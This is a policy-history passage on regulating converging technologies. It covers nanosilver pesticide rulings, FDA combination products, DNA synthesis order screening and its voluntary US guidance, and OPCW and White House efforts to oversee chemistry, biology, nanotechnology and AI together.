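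The first concerned a nanosilver product that the Swiss company HeiQ made for textiles. EPA had registered it in December 2011 for four years. To assess the danger to small children who might chew treated cloth, EPA divided a dose that had caused no harm in animals by the dose a child might receive. Under its rule, a result of 1,000 or less meant the risk had to be reduced. For cloth with a surface coating, the result was exactly 1,000, yet EPA found no cause for concern. In November 2013 the court overturned that finding because EPA had not followed its own rule. But the court accepted EPA's decision to base the calculation on toddlers rather than infants.

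The second case concerned a nanosilver additive for plastics and textiles from the American company Nanosilva, which EPA had registered in 2015. EPA argued that the additive was in the public interest because it used and released less silver than older silver pesticides. The court accepted both points in May 2017. But the total amount of silver in the environment would fall only if manufacturers replaced older pesticides with the additive, rather than adding it to products that had never contained silver. EPA had no evidence for its assumption that manufacturers would make this switch, so the court cancelled the registration.

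In the first case, the court corrected EPA's use of a numerical limit, and in the second it rejected an unsupported prediction about the market. It did not decide in either case whether nanosilver is safe. The second judgment has wider implications because the court required evidence about how a new technology would affect the use of older ones, which tests on the product alone cannot provide.

The environmental evidence shows why the total matters. Hansen and colleagues report that as little as 4 micrograms of silver particles per litre strongly affected freshwater algae. One model predicted environmental concentrations roughly 1,000 times lower, at a few nanograms (billionths of a gram) per litre. But companies registering silver under REACH had estimated a safe level for fresh water of only 40 nanograms per litre, about ten times the predicted concentration. A large new market for silver-treated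 products could use up much of that margin. Scientists also disagreed about whether the particles did more harm than the ions they released.

EU pesticide law now differs from TSCA on this point. Under a 2012 regulation on products that kill bacteria and other pests, approval of an active ingredient covers its nanoscale form only if the approval explicitly says so.

### Combination products at the Food and Drug Administration

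Medicines regulators dealt with products that combined several fields long before nanotechnology became popular. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate centres for drugs, medical devices, and biological products such as vaccines. A combination product contains at least two of these product types, so the FDA must decide which centre will take the lead. By law, it must base this decision on the product's primary mode of action, which the FDA defines as the action that contributes most to the treatment's intended effect.

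*Nanotechnology*, a 2016 primer by the Congressional Research Service, describes an experimental cancer treatment that illustrates the test. A gold shell a few nanometres thick carries a drug and attaches to a cancer cell. Doctors shine infrared light on the shell, which heats up, kills nearby cells and bursts, releasing the drug into the tumour. Heating tissue is a device function, while the drug acts chemically. The device centre would lead the review if the heat were expected to do most of the killing, and the drug centre would lead it if the drug were.

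When nobody can tell at an early stage which action matters more, the FDA looks for a centre that already reviews combination products raising similar questions. If there is none, it chooses the centre with the most expertise on the product's main safety and effectiveness questions. A company can formally request a decision, and if the FDA does not answer within 60 days, the company's own recommendation stands.

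The test determines which centre leads the review, and usually what kind of application the company must submit. This prevents a product from having several competing reviewers or none. But it doesn't determine what testing the company must do or how reviewers should assess the way the parts affect one another. The lead centre can consult the others, and how well that works depends on the staff and the questions they ask.

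The test is also based on which part of a product provides the main benefit, but the greatest danger may come from another part. A drug-coated stent is a small metal tube that holds an artery open while its coating prevents scar tissue from blocking it again. The FDA's device centre leads because the stent's main purpose is to keep the artery open. In 2006, doctors became concerned about dangerous blood clots forming long after the operation, partly because the drug could slow the healing of tissue over the metal. This was an interaction risk, since the clots came from the drug and the metal together. The FDA could address the risk because it had authority over the whole product, and it convened outside experts that December.

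The FDA applies its normal standards to nanomaterials. In non-binding guidance, it asks companies to consider whether small size changes how a product behaves, sometimes for particles up to 1,000 nanometres. The largest test of this approach was the Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna, which use fatty nanoparticles to carry genetic instructions into cells. The FDA's centre for biological products assessed the instructions and the particles together.

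### How well existing law coped

The European Environment Agency, which gives EU policymakers information and assessments but does not regulate companies, published the chapter by Hansen and colleagues. An earlier agency report drew lessons from cases such as asbestos, in which governments ignored early warnings. Hansen and colleagues compared governments' handling of nanomaterials with those lessons and judged the response "patchy at best". They thought officials had been slow, and sometimes complacent, about collecting basic facts such as how much of each material companies made.

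They also doubted that regulators could examine nanomaterials one by one. By one estimate, a single type of carbon nanotube could come in 50,000 versions that differ in structure, length, coating and production. A regulator examining 100 versions a year would need 500 years to get through them. Few of these versions will ever be on sale, but the example shows why regulators need reliable ways of grouping similar materials.

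The European Commission took the opposite view in its 2008 and 2012 reviews of EU law, arguing that existing law already covered nanomaterials in principle and that, like other chemicals, some were toxic and some were not. This was a reasonable position. Other official and independent reviews also found that existing laws covered nanomaterials, though they raised concerns that the laws did not distinguish them from ordinary forms of the same substances. Even Hansen and colleagues conceded that governments had done better than with earlier technologies.

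Later events supported much of the criticism that regulation was slow. The chapter warned that the next revision of REACH relevant to nanomaterials might not come before 2019, and the new requirements applied from 2020, thirteen years after the law entered into force. In the United States, the compulsory rule came nine years after the voluntary programme. EPA's inspector general complained in 2011 that the agency had no formal process for sharing the information it might collect on nanomaterials and relied too much on industry data.

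The toxicity evidence does not support treating all nanomaterials alike. In 2008, researchers put carbon nanotubes into the body cavities of mice and found that long ones caused inflammation like that from asbestos, while short ones did not. In 2014, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly causing cancer in people, but found too little evidence to classify the others. US government scientists recommend a limit for nanoscale titanium dioxide in workplace air that is an eighth of the limit for larger particles. These findings justify precautions against breathing in certain particles, but they provide little evidence about the risk from particles fixed inside solid products such as tennis rackets.

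Titanium dioxide also shows how hard the evidence can be to interpret. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer consider the pigment safe in food, because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and the EU banned this use in 2022. But that year an EU court annulled the classification of some titanium dioxide powders as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled. The court found that the Commission's scientific advisers, who had relied on an experiment in which rats developed lung tumours, had not properly allowed for the particles clumping together and taking up more space in the lungs. The EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2025.

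Nobody has shown that engineered nanomaterials have caused widespread disease. This is some evidence that existing law coped, but it is limited because such disease could take decades to appear, as asbestos cancers often do, and poor records make it hard for researchers to find out who breathed in which nanomaterials. How long to wait is also partly a political decision. Falkner and Jaspers (2012) point out in *Regulating Nanotechnologies* that science alone cannot determine whether a government should delay action until it knows more or restrict a product in the meantime.

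Existing law worked best where companies needed permission or a review before selling a product, as with medicines, pesticides and new chemicals. The regulator could then demand information or set limits, and a court could examine the regulator's reasons. It worked worst for new forms of familiar chemicals, which companies could sell before regulators knew about them.

### Which interaction risks the laws could register

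Regulators can assess an interaction risk under these laws when the technologies are combined in a product that a company must submit for review. The FDA, for example, could study a stent's drug and metal together. Pesticide law could also cover an effect outside the product, such as silver from a washing machine harming the bacteria in a sewage works, because the EPA must consider environmental effects before it registers a pesticide.

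These laws are less suited to risks that build up across several products. A company applying to register a nanosilver pesticide knows how much silver its own product releases, but not how much other companies will add to clothes, plastics and kitchenware. No company has to calculate the total, and the regulator can do so only if it has the figures.

Separate reviews can also miss combinations of nanotechnology and biology. The EPA reporting rule leaves out DNA, RNA, proteins, viruses and microorganisms, partly because the agency found that their properties do not depend on size in the same way. It also excludes drugs, pesticides, cosmetics and medical devices, which other laws cover, and so avoids duplicate paperwork. But if a laboratory attached a new nanoparticle to a modified virus, the company making the particle might report it to EPA without mentioning the virus, and small amounts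 made only for research would be exempt.

Deliberate misuse is an even larger gap. EPA reviews how people are likely to make, use and dispose of a chemical, but generally not how someone might turn it into a weapon. Nordmann had warned that particles designed to carry medicines into the brain could also carry a harmful agent. The FDA would review whether such a particle was safe and effective for patients, but would not be required to estimate how much the particle might help an attacker.

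The same limits apply to computer chips, nanotechnology's most direct contribution to AI. The reporting rule excludes nanoscale films that form on a surface, which are common in chips, and materials that companies handle only as part of finished articles. When the rule does apply, the chipmaker reports what it knows about the material's amount, release and toxicity, but neither it nor EPA has to consider what the finished chips will compute.

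## Synthetic biology and the screening of DNA orders

Computing and biology converged most directly in synthetic biology, which uses engineering methods to design and build biological parts and organisms. By the early 2000s a biologist could download a gene's sequence, edit it on a computer and order the DNA from a company that assembled it from chemicals. The existing safety rules dated from the 1970s, when researchers moved natural genes between organisms in their own laboratories.

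### The recombinant DNA guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources, often to copy it in bacteria. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out that many of the people who first made it were biochemists, who had less practice than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms. Some leading scientists called for a voluntary pause in the experiments until an international conference could assess them. At the conference, held at Asilomar in California in 1975, participants agreed that researchers should make containment part of each experiment's design and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

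NIH issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, every institution that received NIH money for this research had to set up a biosafety committee. The committee now needs at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the local community. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, but *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* reports that other federal agencies adopted them and that they influenced companies. As scientists learned more about the risks, NIH relaxed the rules and left more decisions to local committees.

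The NIH guidelines dealt with accidents in known laboratories and were written with natural DNA in mind. Under them, cloning the natural human insulin gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment. In 1977, Herbert Boyer, co-founder of the early biotechnology company Genentech, instead arranged for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes this as a way around the guidelines. The artificial gene was arguably safer, since its makers knew exactly what it contained. But the episode showed that a rule written for natural material might not cover the same material made from chemicals. NIH did not add synthetic DNA to the title of its guidelines until 2013.

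### From the laboratory to the supplier

American law controls the most dangerous pathogens by controlling samples of them. The government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten health or farming, and requires permission to keep or transfer them. This works well as long as the only way to get a pathogen is from someone who already has it.

In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from a published sequence and DNA bought from a company. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) notes that the result did not surprise virologists, who had known since the early 1980s that a DNA copy of the virus's genome could produce the virus. The policy debate changed because the Stony Brook team had not needed a sample of the virus. This was an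 interaction risk, because public sequence databases and commercial DNA synthesis together weakened a safeguard that neither would have weakened alone.

Anyone can copy a digital sequence, and many thousands of laboratories can use a piece of DNA, but few companies could make long pieces to order. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist in biological weapons, put the number at about 50 in *Double-Edged DNA* (2010), most of them in the United States, Germany and China. A supplier can check both the sequence and the customer before it makes the DNA, which a database or a university safety committee cannot do.

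In *Synthetic Genomics*, Garfinkel, Endy and colleagues (2007) set out options for DNA suppliers, owners of DNA-making machines and scientists who use the DNA. One option was to require owners to register their machines or obtain licences. They made no formal recommendations, but according to *Safety by design*, they found screening by suppliers to be the most effective and practical option.

Some suppliers were already screening orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotechnology, a company in Washington State, began testing software that compared orders with the sequences of known pathogens. When the software found a close match, an expert at the company looked into the customer and the purpose of the order. In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory ordered two genes of a newly discovered virus, probably for a vaccine, and Blue Heron filled the order after a careful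 review. By 2010 its experts had examined many such matches without finding a customer who meant harm. The company's experience doesn't show whether screening deterred such people or hardly any had tried.

Publicity pushed other companies to act. In June 2006 a journalist at the *Guardian* had a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. That summer Blue Heron and six competitors formed a consortium to make their safeguards more consistent, and by October 2007 they had agreed with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. But the consortium depended on volunteers and gradually stopped working.

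The companies also wanted to influence any regulation. In 2004 Congress had made it a crime to produce smallpox virus without permission, but the law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that they might unknowingly help a customer commit a serious crime. Their fear was reasonable, and the law showed how legislators can write a bad rule for a technology they are only beginning to understand.

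### The industry protocol of 2009

In 2009 DNA suppliers disagreed over how thoroughly to screen orders. The two largest, DNA2.0 in California and GeneArt in Germany, proposed replacing human experts with an automatic comparison against a fixed list, which would have been faster and cheaper. Others objected that this was weaker than what many companies already did, and the two companies had withdrawn the proposal by September. On 3 November a group founded by five smaller German firms completed a code of conduct that kept the human experts.

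Sixteen days later DNA2.0, GeneArt, Blue Heron and two other companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and published a protocol of their own. According to their announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, they together held about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Tucker found the two sets of rules remarkably similar. The German group had written its code openly, but the larger companies had negotiated theirs in secret, and smaller firms feared they would have no say in later changes.

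Under the consortium's protocol, the supplier checks both the customer and the sequence. It asks customers for their contact details and institution, and compares their names with government lists of people and organisations it may not sell to. Software compares every ordered sequence with databases of known organisms. If a sequence matches a pathogen or toxin, an expert decides whether to accept the order, investigate the customer further or refuse. The supplier must refuse orders for a complete virus or working toxin on the select-agent list, and must report suspicious customers to the police. It keeps its records for eight years, the period in which prosecutors could bring charges.

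### The US guidance of 2010

In December 2006 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises federal agencies on the misuse of biology, had recommended that the government require suppliers to screen orders. It also wanted federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that complied. A group of officials from several agencies began considering the advice in June 2007 and chose voluntary guidelines instead. According to Tucker, they were concerned that binding rules might hinder research, put American suppliers at a disadvantage and soon be out of date.

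The US health department published *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* in October 2010. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a later legal review, identifies it as the first national guidance of its kind in the world. Under the guidance, suppliers' two main responsibilities are to know who is buying and whether the order contains a "sequence of concern". A match is only a reason to ask more questions, since most people who order pathogen genes are studying disease. A supplier that still has doubts should contact the FBI.

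Several commenters on the draft wanted suppliers to screen for dangerous genes from any organism, not only regulated ones. The health department refused because nobody could yet write clear criteria for recognising such genes. A National Academies study published that August supported the department's reasoning, finding that scientists could not predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Screening therefore relied on a list of known threats, and how long that list would remain adequate depended on progress in computing.

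Because the guidance was voluntary, a supplier could ignore it without penalty, although the laws on select agents and exports still applied. Even a scientist with a federal grant could buy from a company that did not screen. Yet Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, concluded in *DNA Synthesis and Biosecurity* (2015) that a large majority of the industry was complying after five years. By contrast, EPA's voluntary programme for nanomaterials, which began two years before the guidance, had reached only a small part of the nanomaterials market.

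Much of the difference probably came from the industries themselves. Hundreds of manufacturers made nanomaterials and had little reason to report them, whereas five companies dominated DNA synthesis, and a single misused order could have damaged them all. Tucker also argued that suppliers had little to gain by dropping out, because screening was cheap, the black market was tiny, and large customers such as the drug company AstraZeneca insisted on screening.

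His argument depended on DNA staying fairly expensive. If checking an order costs $5, the check adds 1 per cent to a $500 order, but 10 per cent if the price of the same DNA falls to $50. Carter and Friedman warned in 2015 that falling prices and foreign competitors that might not screen would make compliance harder over the next five years. They also expected more laboratories to make DNA on their own machines, which would leave suppliers with no order to screen. They proposed, among other measures, making screening a condition of federal funding, as the biosecurity board had recommended in 2006. The White House took up that idea only in 2023 and put it in doubt in 2025.

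### Convergence in the advice on biosecurity

Meanwhile, worries about biology's growing links with nanotechnology and materials science had led the National Academies to set up a committee on future biological weapons, which reported in *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006). Few official bodies have been asked about an interaction risk as directly as this committee, whose instructions included estimating how far several advancing technologies together "could result in a synergistic effect" within five to ten years.

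The committee sorted technologies by what they let people do instead of listing future threats, because it expected any list to be out of date within months. Its four categories were finding new biological variety, designing particular molecules or organisms, understanding and manipulating living systems, and producing or delivering biological materials. The scheme could include both DNA synthesis and nanotechnology, and an analyst could use it to consider what an advance in design would mean if delivery also improved. The committee's example was small compounds that regulate the body's own systems, which had become more worrying as medical researchers found better ways to deliver drugs to their targets.

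This was a better answer than the one the National Research Council's nanotechnology committee gave on AI in the same year. Both committees doubted that anyone could make detailed forecasts, but the biosecurity committee offered a method for thinking about combinations and asked the government to keep reassessing them. It also recommended that Congress create an independent group of scientists to advise the intelligence agencies.

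The committee's proposals for acting on the risks were more modest. It thought that restricting the flow of scientific information would do more harm than good, and instead proposed a "web of protection" that included codes of ethics, scientific expertise in the security agencies and stronger public health services. An intelligence agency could pass on a good warning about two technologies, but could not make a DNA supplier or a software company change its practices.

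Stanley Lemon, a co-chair of the committee, told the federal biosecurity board when he presented the study that convergence "poses special risks that are difficult to anticipate". The board was more interested in the people convergence brought into biology. Its 2010 report, *Addressing Biosecurity Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology*, examined the variety of people in the field, and a 2011 report dealt with amateurs and with scientists from outside the life sciences. These newcomers might never have dealt with a biosafety committee. The board recommended that institutions review synthetic biology research, though such review does little about people who work outside institutions. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center, an online resource, the board thought its earlier proposals for overseeing research open to misuse would cover much of the work in synthetic biology.

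### The presidential commission's report

In May 2010 scientists at the Venter Institute announced that they had assembled a bacterial genome from chemicals and used it to take over a cell of another species. President Barack Obama asked his bioethics commission to review the field the same day. In its December report, *New Directions*, the commission, chaired by the political scientist Amy Gutmann, concluded that the experiment had not created life, because the cell already existed, and that synthetic biology was an extension of earlier genetic research. This second conclusion also mattered in the dispute over whether the field needed a separate ethics.

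The commission found the risks limited for the time being and saw no need for a moratorium, new regulations or a new agency. It recommended "prudent vigilance", which means assessing benefits and dangers before a project begins and as the technology spreads, and limiting its use when necessary. The developer of a microbe designed to break down spilled oil, for instance, would assess the risks first and perhaps release it in stages. The commission also recommended "regulatory parsimony", or no more oversight than safety, security and fairness require. In The Scientist's *Q&A*, Gutmann described the result as a middle way between letting science "rip" and stopping it until all the risks were under control.

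The commission gave the job of prudent vigilance to the Executive Office of the President. Seven of its 18 recommendations set a deadline of 18 months for a first step. The White House was to review federal spending on the field, look for gaps in how agencies assessed the release of synthetic organisms, and plan ethics training for engineers and others who came to biology from other fields. It was also to assess the security risks from institutions and amateurs. If that assessment found serious unmanaged risks, the commission said, the government should consider making some oversight compulsory for all researchers, whoever paid for their work.

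According to BioEdge's *Synthetic biology report under fire*, a coalition of 58 environmental, public interest and religious groups accused the commission of ignoring the precautionary principle and trusting too much in "suicide genes", which are meant to kill engineered organisms that escape. Friends of the Earth's *The President's Bioethics Commission Misses the Mark* (2010) praised the commission's open meetings but judged its draft recommendations far too weak to protect health and the environment. The commission had, however, asked for a risk assessment before any release, with limited exceptions. The groups had a stronger case for more federal oversight, because the commission could not enforce its plan.

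The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, began tracking the recommendations on a public scorecard in February 2012. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Biology Policy Gets Dismal Score Card* reported that the government had fulfilled none of the 18 recommendations and had done nothing on seven. This count was a little unfair, because the deadline was four months away and some of the recommendations, such as continuing to talk to other countries, could never be finished. The deadline had passed by the next update in July. Medical Xpress' *Synthetic Biology Scorecard finds federal agencies responding to bioethics report* (2012) reported that agencies had started work but had not fully addressed any recommendation. They had not finished the security assessment that was supposed to show whether voluntary oversight was enough.

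### A control point without legal force

DNA order screening was still the most successful response to an interaction risk in this period. Companies and officials identified the point where digital information became biological material, and they put a safeguard there before anyone was known to have used ordered DNA in an attack. They did this without an accurate forecast of how synthetic biology would develop. The guidance was also cheaper and quicker to introduce than a law would have been.

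It was a partial success, however, and the evidence for it is weaker than the high rate of compliance suggests. Carter and Friedman's finding shows that most of the industry followed the guidance, but not how reliably its checks would have caught a dangerous order. The German group considered testing its members with fake orders, but the government set up no inspections. Market share is also a poor measure of protection, because customers can choose a company that doesn't screen. Tucker warned that even one company outside the system made everyone less safe. Some researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, since turning DNA into a working pathogen takes practical skill that no sequence provides. If they were right, both screening and the gaps in it mattered less.

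The case for voluntary guidance was good in 2010, when suppliers were still arguing over methods and scientists could not define a dangerous gene. It weakened as the methods settled and prices fell. The health department had promised regular reviews, but Epstein and colleagues found no concerted effort to carry one out until 2018, and that attempt soon stalled. No law required a review, so the safeguard went largely unexamined while the computing it depended on changed.

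The lack of legal force also meant that nobody could go to court just because a supplier chose not to screen. By contrast, an environmental group could challenge the registration of nanosilver because a statute set out what the regulator had to show. Tucker thought that fear of a negligence suit might keep suppliers careful, but such a suit could come only after an attack, and the victims would have to trace the DNA to the company that made it.

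## Attempts to oversee several technologies together

The genome ethics programme, the nanomaterial rules and DNA order screening each dealt with one field. From 2009, officials and scholars also tried to cover several fields at once. The US government set up a committee for all emerging technologies, the international body that oversees the chemical weapons ban studied how chemistry was merging with biology, and scholars proposed new institutions.

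### The White House committee

In March 2010 Tom Kalil, a White House science official, told a conference on nanotechnology's risks and social effects that the government would create a group on emerging technologies. According to *New OSTP Group Will Address Nanotechnology Issues* (Bergeson, 2010), the White House intended it as a forum where agencies could discuss new policy questions. The group became the Emerging Technologies Interagency Policy Coordination Committee.

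The Emerging Technologies Interagency Policy Coordination Committee (IPC) consisted of officials of assistant-secretary rank from about 20 agencies, according to Evans in *Emerging Technologies IPC Has Inaugural Meeting*. Its three co-chairs were John Holdren, the president's science adviser; Cass Sunstein, who ran the office that reviews federal regulations; and Islam Siddiqui, the chief agricultural trade negotiator. At the first meeting, the co-chairs said they wanted oversight that would keep people safe without stifling innovation, stigmatising new technologies or creating trade barriers. None of the three led a health, safety or security agency, which may help explain why they worried as much about too much regulation as about too little.

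On 11 March 2011 the co-chairs sent the heads of all federal departments and agencies a memorandum, *Principles for Regulation and Oversight of Emerging Technologies* (Holdren, Sunstein and Siddiqui, 2011). They named nanotechnology, synthetic biology and genetic engineering as examples of such technologies, and asked agencies to use the best available evidence, involve the public, weigh costs against benefits and adapt as knowledge improved. They also asked agencies to consider not regulating a technology if they could find no significant problem specific to it or its use.

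The co-chairs also wanted agencies to assess risks with reasonable consistency across technologies. This would help a company dealing with several regulators, but it would not by itself reveal risks that arise when technologies interact.

The principles also had little legal force. They applied only "to the extent permitted by law", and agencies were to recognise the limits of their statutes and defer to whichever body had authority. The co-chairs had to accept the first condition because White House officials cannot rewrite acts of Congress. However, they did not ask agencies to report risks that no statute covered, though they could have.

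Three months later, on 9 June, the committee issued separate principles for nanotechnology. Kalil's *Responsible Realization of Nanotechnology's Full Potential* presented them as an extension of the general principles, but they were more specific. According to a law firm's analysis, Bergeson & Campbell's *White House ETIPC Releases Policy Principles Concerning Regulation and Oversight of Nanotechnology* (2011), the committee advised agencies to consider a material's new properties, not just its size, and warned them against judging nanomaterials as a group to be harmless or harmful.

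Some laws let a regulator demand data only after it has shown a risk, a problem EPA had faced with nanoscale forms of existing chemicals. The committee's most useful advice was that agencies in this position should look for other legal ways to get the data. It also accepted that nanotechnology might eventually need new laws, whereas in 1986 the government had said that existing laws were enough for biotechnology. EPA and the FDA published their own proposals on nanomaterials on the same day as the principles, but EPA's compulsory reporting rule took another six years.

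The committee was less visible in synthetic biology. President Obama's bioethics commission had asked the Executive Office of the President to coordinate its recommendations, and the committee was an obvious place to do so. But in February 2012, as the Center for Genetics and Society reported, the Woodrow Wilson Center's scorecard listed "no activities identified" there for the first recommendation, a review of federal spending. The scorecard relied on public information, so officials may have discussed the subject privately.

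The committee's best-documented later work also concerned a single field. In July 2015 the Executive Office of the President (2015) created a biotechnology working group under the committee, with members from the White House, the EPA, the FDA and the Department of Agriculture. The group had a year to take steps to make regulation clearer and better coordinated. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2015) invited public comments that autumn. In *On Revision of the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology*, Oye, Maunsell and colleagues (2016) advised the group on products that fell under more than one agency or into the gaps between them.

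The White House published the resulting guide to the agencies' responsibilities in January 2017. That month, the FDA proposed leaving the regulation of some genetically engineered mosquitoes to the EPA. The FDA had been reviewing one such mosquito as an animal drug, although it was meant to reduce the number of wild mosquitoes, which made it more like a pesticide. Coordination works well when two agencies have a claim to the same product, but it can't give any agency authority over a product that no statute covers.

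The last clear trace of the committee is a letter of 1 November 2016 from a trade association, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (2016), commenting on the draft guide. No announcement of its end is known, and it probably lapsed when the administration changed in January 2017. None of its known publications assesses two technologies together. AI was handled elsewhere. The Obama White House's web page *NSTC Committee on Technology* lists separate subcommittees for machine learning and AI and for nanoscale science.

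A later proposal for White House coordination was narrower still. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* describes a 2025 plan for a coordination office in the Executive Office of the President that would deal only with biotechnology.

### The working group on chemistry and biology

Separate treaties ban chemical and biological weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and only a few permanent staff. Both treaties cover toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The Royal Society's *The Chemical Weapons Convention and convergent trends* (2013) points out that incubation periods and contagion clearly set some biological weapons apart from chemical ones,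 but that convergence makes the distinction harder to apply to agents such as toxins.

The OPCW's inspection system was designed for the chemical industry of the late 1980s. Since then, companies have begun to make more chemicals with engineered microbes and enzymes, and chemists have learned to build molecules that once came only from living things. In 2011 the OPCW's director-general set up a temporary working group to study these changes, and *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014) is its final report. He wanted a practical assessment because most articles on the subject discussed what was possible in theory.

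The group's instructions covered benefits as well as risks. Its members had to examine how companies used biology to make chemicals and how chemists could make biological agents. They also had to consider which other sciences were converging with chemistry, whether there were early signs of a major change, and how experts on the two treaties could work together.

The group had 13 members, according to Mogl (2013) in *On the Convergence of Chemistry and Biology*. They included scientists from universities and defence laboratories, a researcher from the chemical company DuPont and a United Nations official. The first chair, Robert Mathews, worked for Australia's defence research organisation, and his successor, William Kane, was a consultant to Monsanto. The group met four times between November 2011 and November 2013, and invited speakers from commercial biotechnology and amateur biology.

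The group's findings were mostly reassuring. It cited an estimate that biological processes would account for about 10 per cent of chemical production by 2020, but saw no advantage in using them to make nerve or blister agents. Moving a new process from the laboratory to a factory also took years and a great deal of money. The group recognised that this was less of an obstacle for the most potent toxins, because a small quantity could be dangerous.

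The group actually assessed an interaction risk when it discussed peptides, short chains of amino acids that help to regulate the body. Some commentators feared that states would turn peptides into incapacitating weapons. The group thought this danger might be overstated because the body quickly breaks peptides down and absorbs most of them poorly. But drug researchers were using nanotechnology to overcome both obstacles, so the group considered biology, chemistry and nanotechnology together. It judged the threat low for now, partly because an expensive medicine is very different from a weapon, and advised the OPCW to learn more about new methods of drug delivery.

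The group also found a weak point in the inspection rules. Governments must declare plants that make more than certain amounts of organic chemicals "by synthesis", and inspectors may visit some of them. If "synthesis" means only conventional chemistry, a factory that uses engineered yeast to make the same chemical as a conventional plant can escape declaration. The group recommended that the term cover any process designed to form a chemical. It added that there might be good scientific reasons to exempt some plants, such as breweries and biofuel producers, so that inspectors would not have to deal with many plants of little relevance to weapons.

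The group was less successful with the question about early signs. It noted that many sciences were converging but named no development that should prompt the OPCW to act. Most of its 19 recommendations were to monitor a subject, review it later or keep experts in contact. It suggested reconvening the group about every five years, which would at least have meant revisiting the question regularly. The National Research Council had made no such arrangement when it set aside Congress's question about AI in 2006.

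### What the two treaties did with the findings

The director-general accepted the group's report and, in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Twenty-First Session* (2014), listed what the organisation would do about each recommendation. For the first 11, which covered subjects from production methods to nanotechnology, he mainly planned more monitoring, some workshops and probable coverage in the scientific advisers' report to the treaty's 2018 review conference. He said a new working group was possible in 2016 or 2017. The existing groups relied partly on voluntary funding, including contributions that year from Britain and Australia.

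The proposal on synthesis went to another temporary working group, on verification. After that group reported, the OPCW's staff planned to consult industry and draft policy proposals. Scientific advisers could recommend a broader meaning, but the member states would have to agree on how to apply it. The treaty's review conferences in 2018 and 2023 both ended without an agreed final document.

Contact with people working on the biological weapons treaty remained mostly informal. Mogl presented the group's early findings at a lunchtime event during a meeting of the treaty's experts in August 2013, and Kane presented the final report at the 2014 meeting. The director-general also planned to invite the chair of the treaty's meetings to The Hague. These exchanges let specialists share information but created no new duty to act under the biological treaty. That treaty also had no equivalent of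 the OPCW's scientific advisory board. In 2022 its members agreed to work towards a mechanism for reviewing new science.

Switzerland has continued to examine the subject through workshops held about every two years since 2014 by Spiez Laboratory, its government laboratory for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2016* (Schmidt and Mogl, 2016) describes discussions among scientists, companies and arms control experts, and states that the report is not an official Swiss position. In November 2018, Mogl and Schmidt presented the latest results, including work on genome editing and synthetic biology, to diplomats at the chemical weapons treaty's review conference (*Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*, 2018). According to Spiez Laboratory's *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026), the series also considered export controls by March 2026.

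The workshops have no authority, but they have drawn attention to new combinations of technologies. *Dual use of artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* describes how one of them explored the possible misuse of AI systems for finding medicines. A thought experiment led to a computer demonstration that such a system could also propose toxic molecules. A treaty inspector visiting a chemical plant would have had no reason to investigate this, because the work happened in software at a company looking for medicines.

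### The proposals for new institutions

The most ambitious American proposal came from J. Clarence Davies, a political scientist who had helped write the plan that created EPA in 1970 and had drafted the original version of the Toxic Substances Control Act. In *Oversight of Next Generation Nanotechnology*, Davies (2009) judged the capability of federal health and safety regulators to be between "very weak" and "useless" after almost 30 years of neglect. He proposed a Department of Environmental and Consumer Protection, whose three main parts would handle oversight, research and assessment, and monitoring.

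Davies expected nanotechnology to merge with other technologies and produce complicated hybrids. One of his examples was a battery under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Researchers had engineered viruses to coat themselves with iron phosphate and attach to carbon nanotubes, and used the resulting material as one of the battery's electrodes. If such a battery went on sale, EPA might examine the materials, another agency would be responsible for the safety of the workers who made it, and a third for the safety of consumers. The department Davies proposed would have had all three responsibilities.

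Davies proposed a department that would have combined six agencies, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanolessons for Revamping Government Oversight of Technology*. The six, which together employed roughly 40,000 people, included EPA, the workplace safety regulator and the agencies that study the oceans, the atmosphere and the country's geology. Davies also wanted a new law on products and staff who could forecast how technologies would develop. He offered the plan as a starting point for discussion and thought many of the changes would take a decade or more. Congress never created the department.

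Gary Marchant, a law professor, and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist, made a much smaller proposal in 2015. They thought governments could not write laws fast enough for emerging technologies, and that companies, professional societies and campaign groups were already producing codes and standards with little coordination. They suggested "governance coordinating committees" that would follow these efforts, point out gaps and overlaps, and bring the parties together. Each committee would have a small staff and rely on persuasion instead of legal power.

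Marchant and Wallach's plan would have done more to coordinate the people governing each technology than to coordinate oversight across technologies. They suggested starting with pilot committees, one for synthetic biology and another for AI and robotics. Each committee could have brought together regulators, companies and scientists in its own field, but someone would still have had to coordinate the two committees to address a risk from AI and synthetic biology together.

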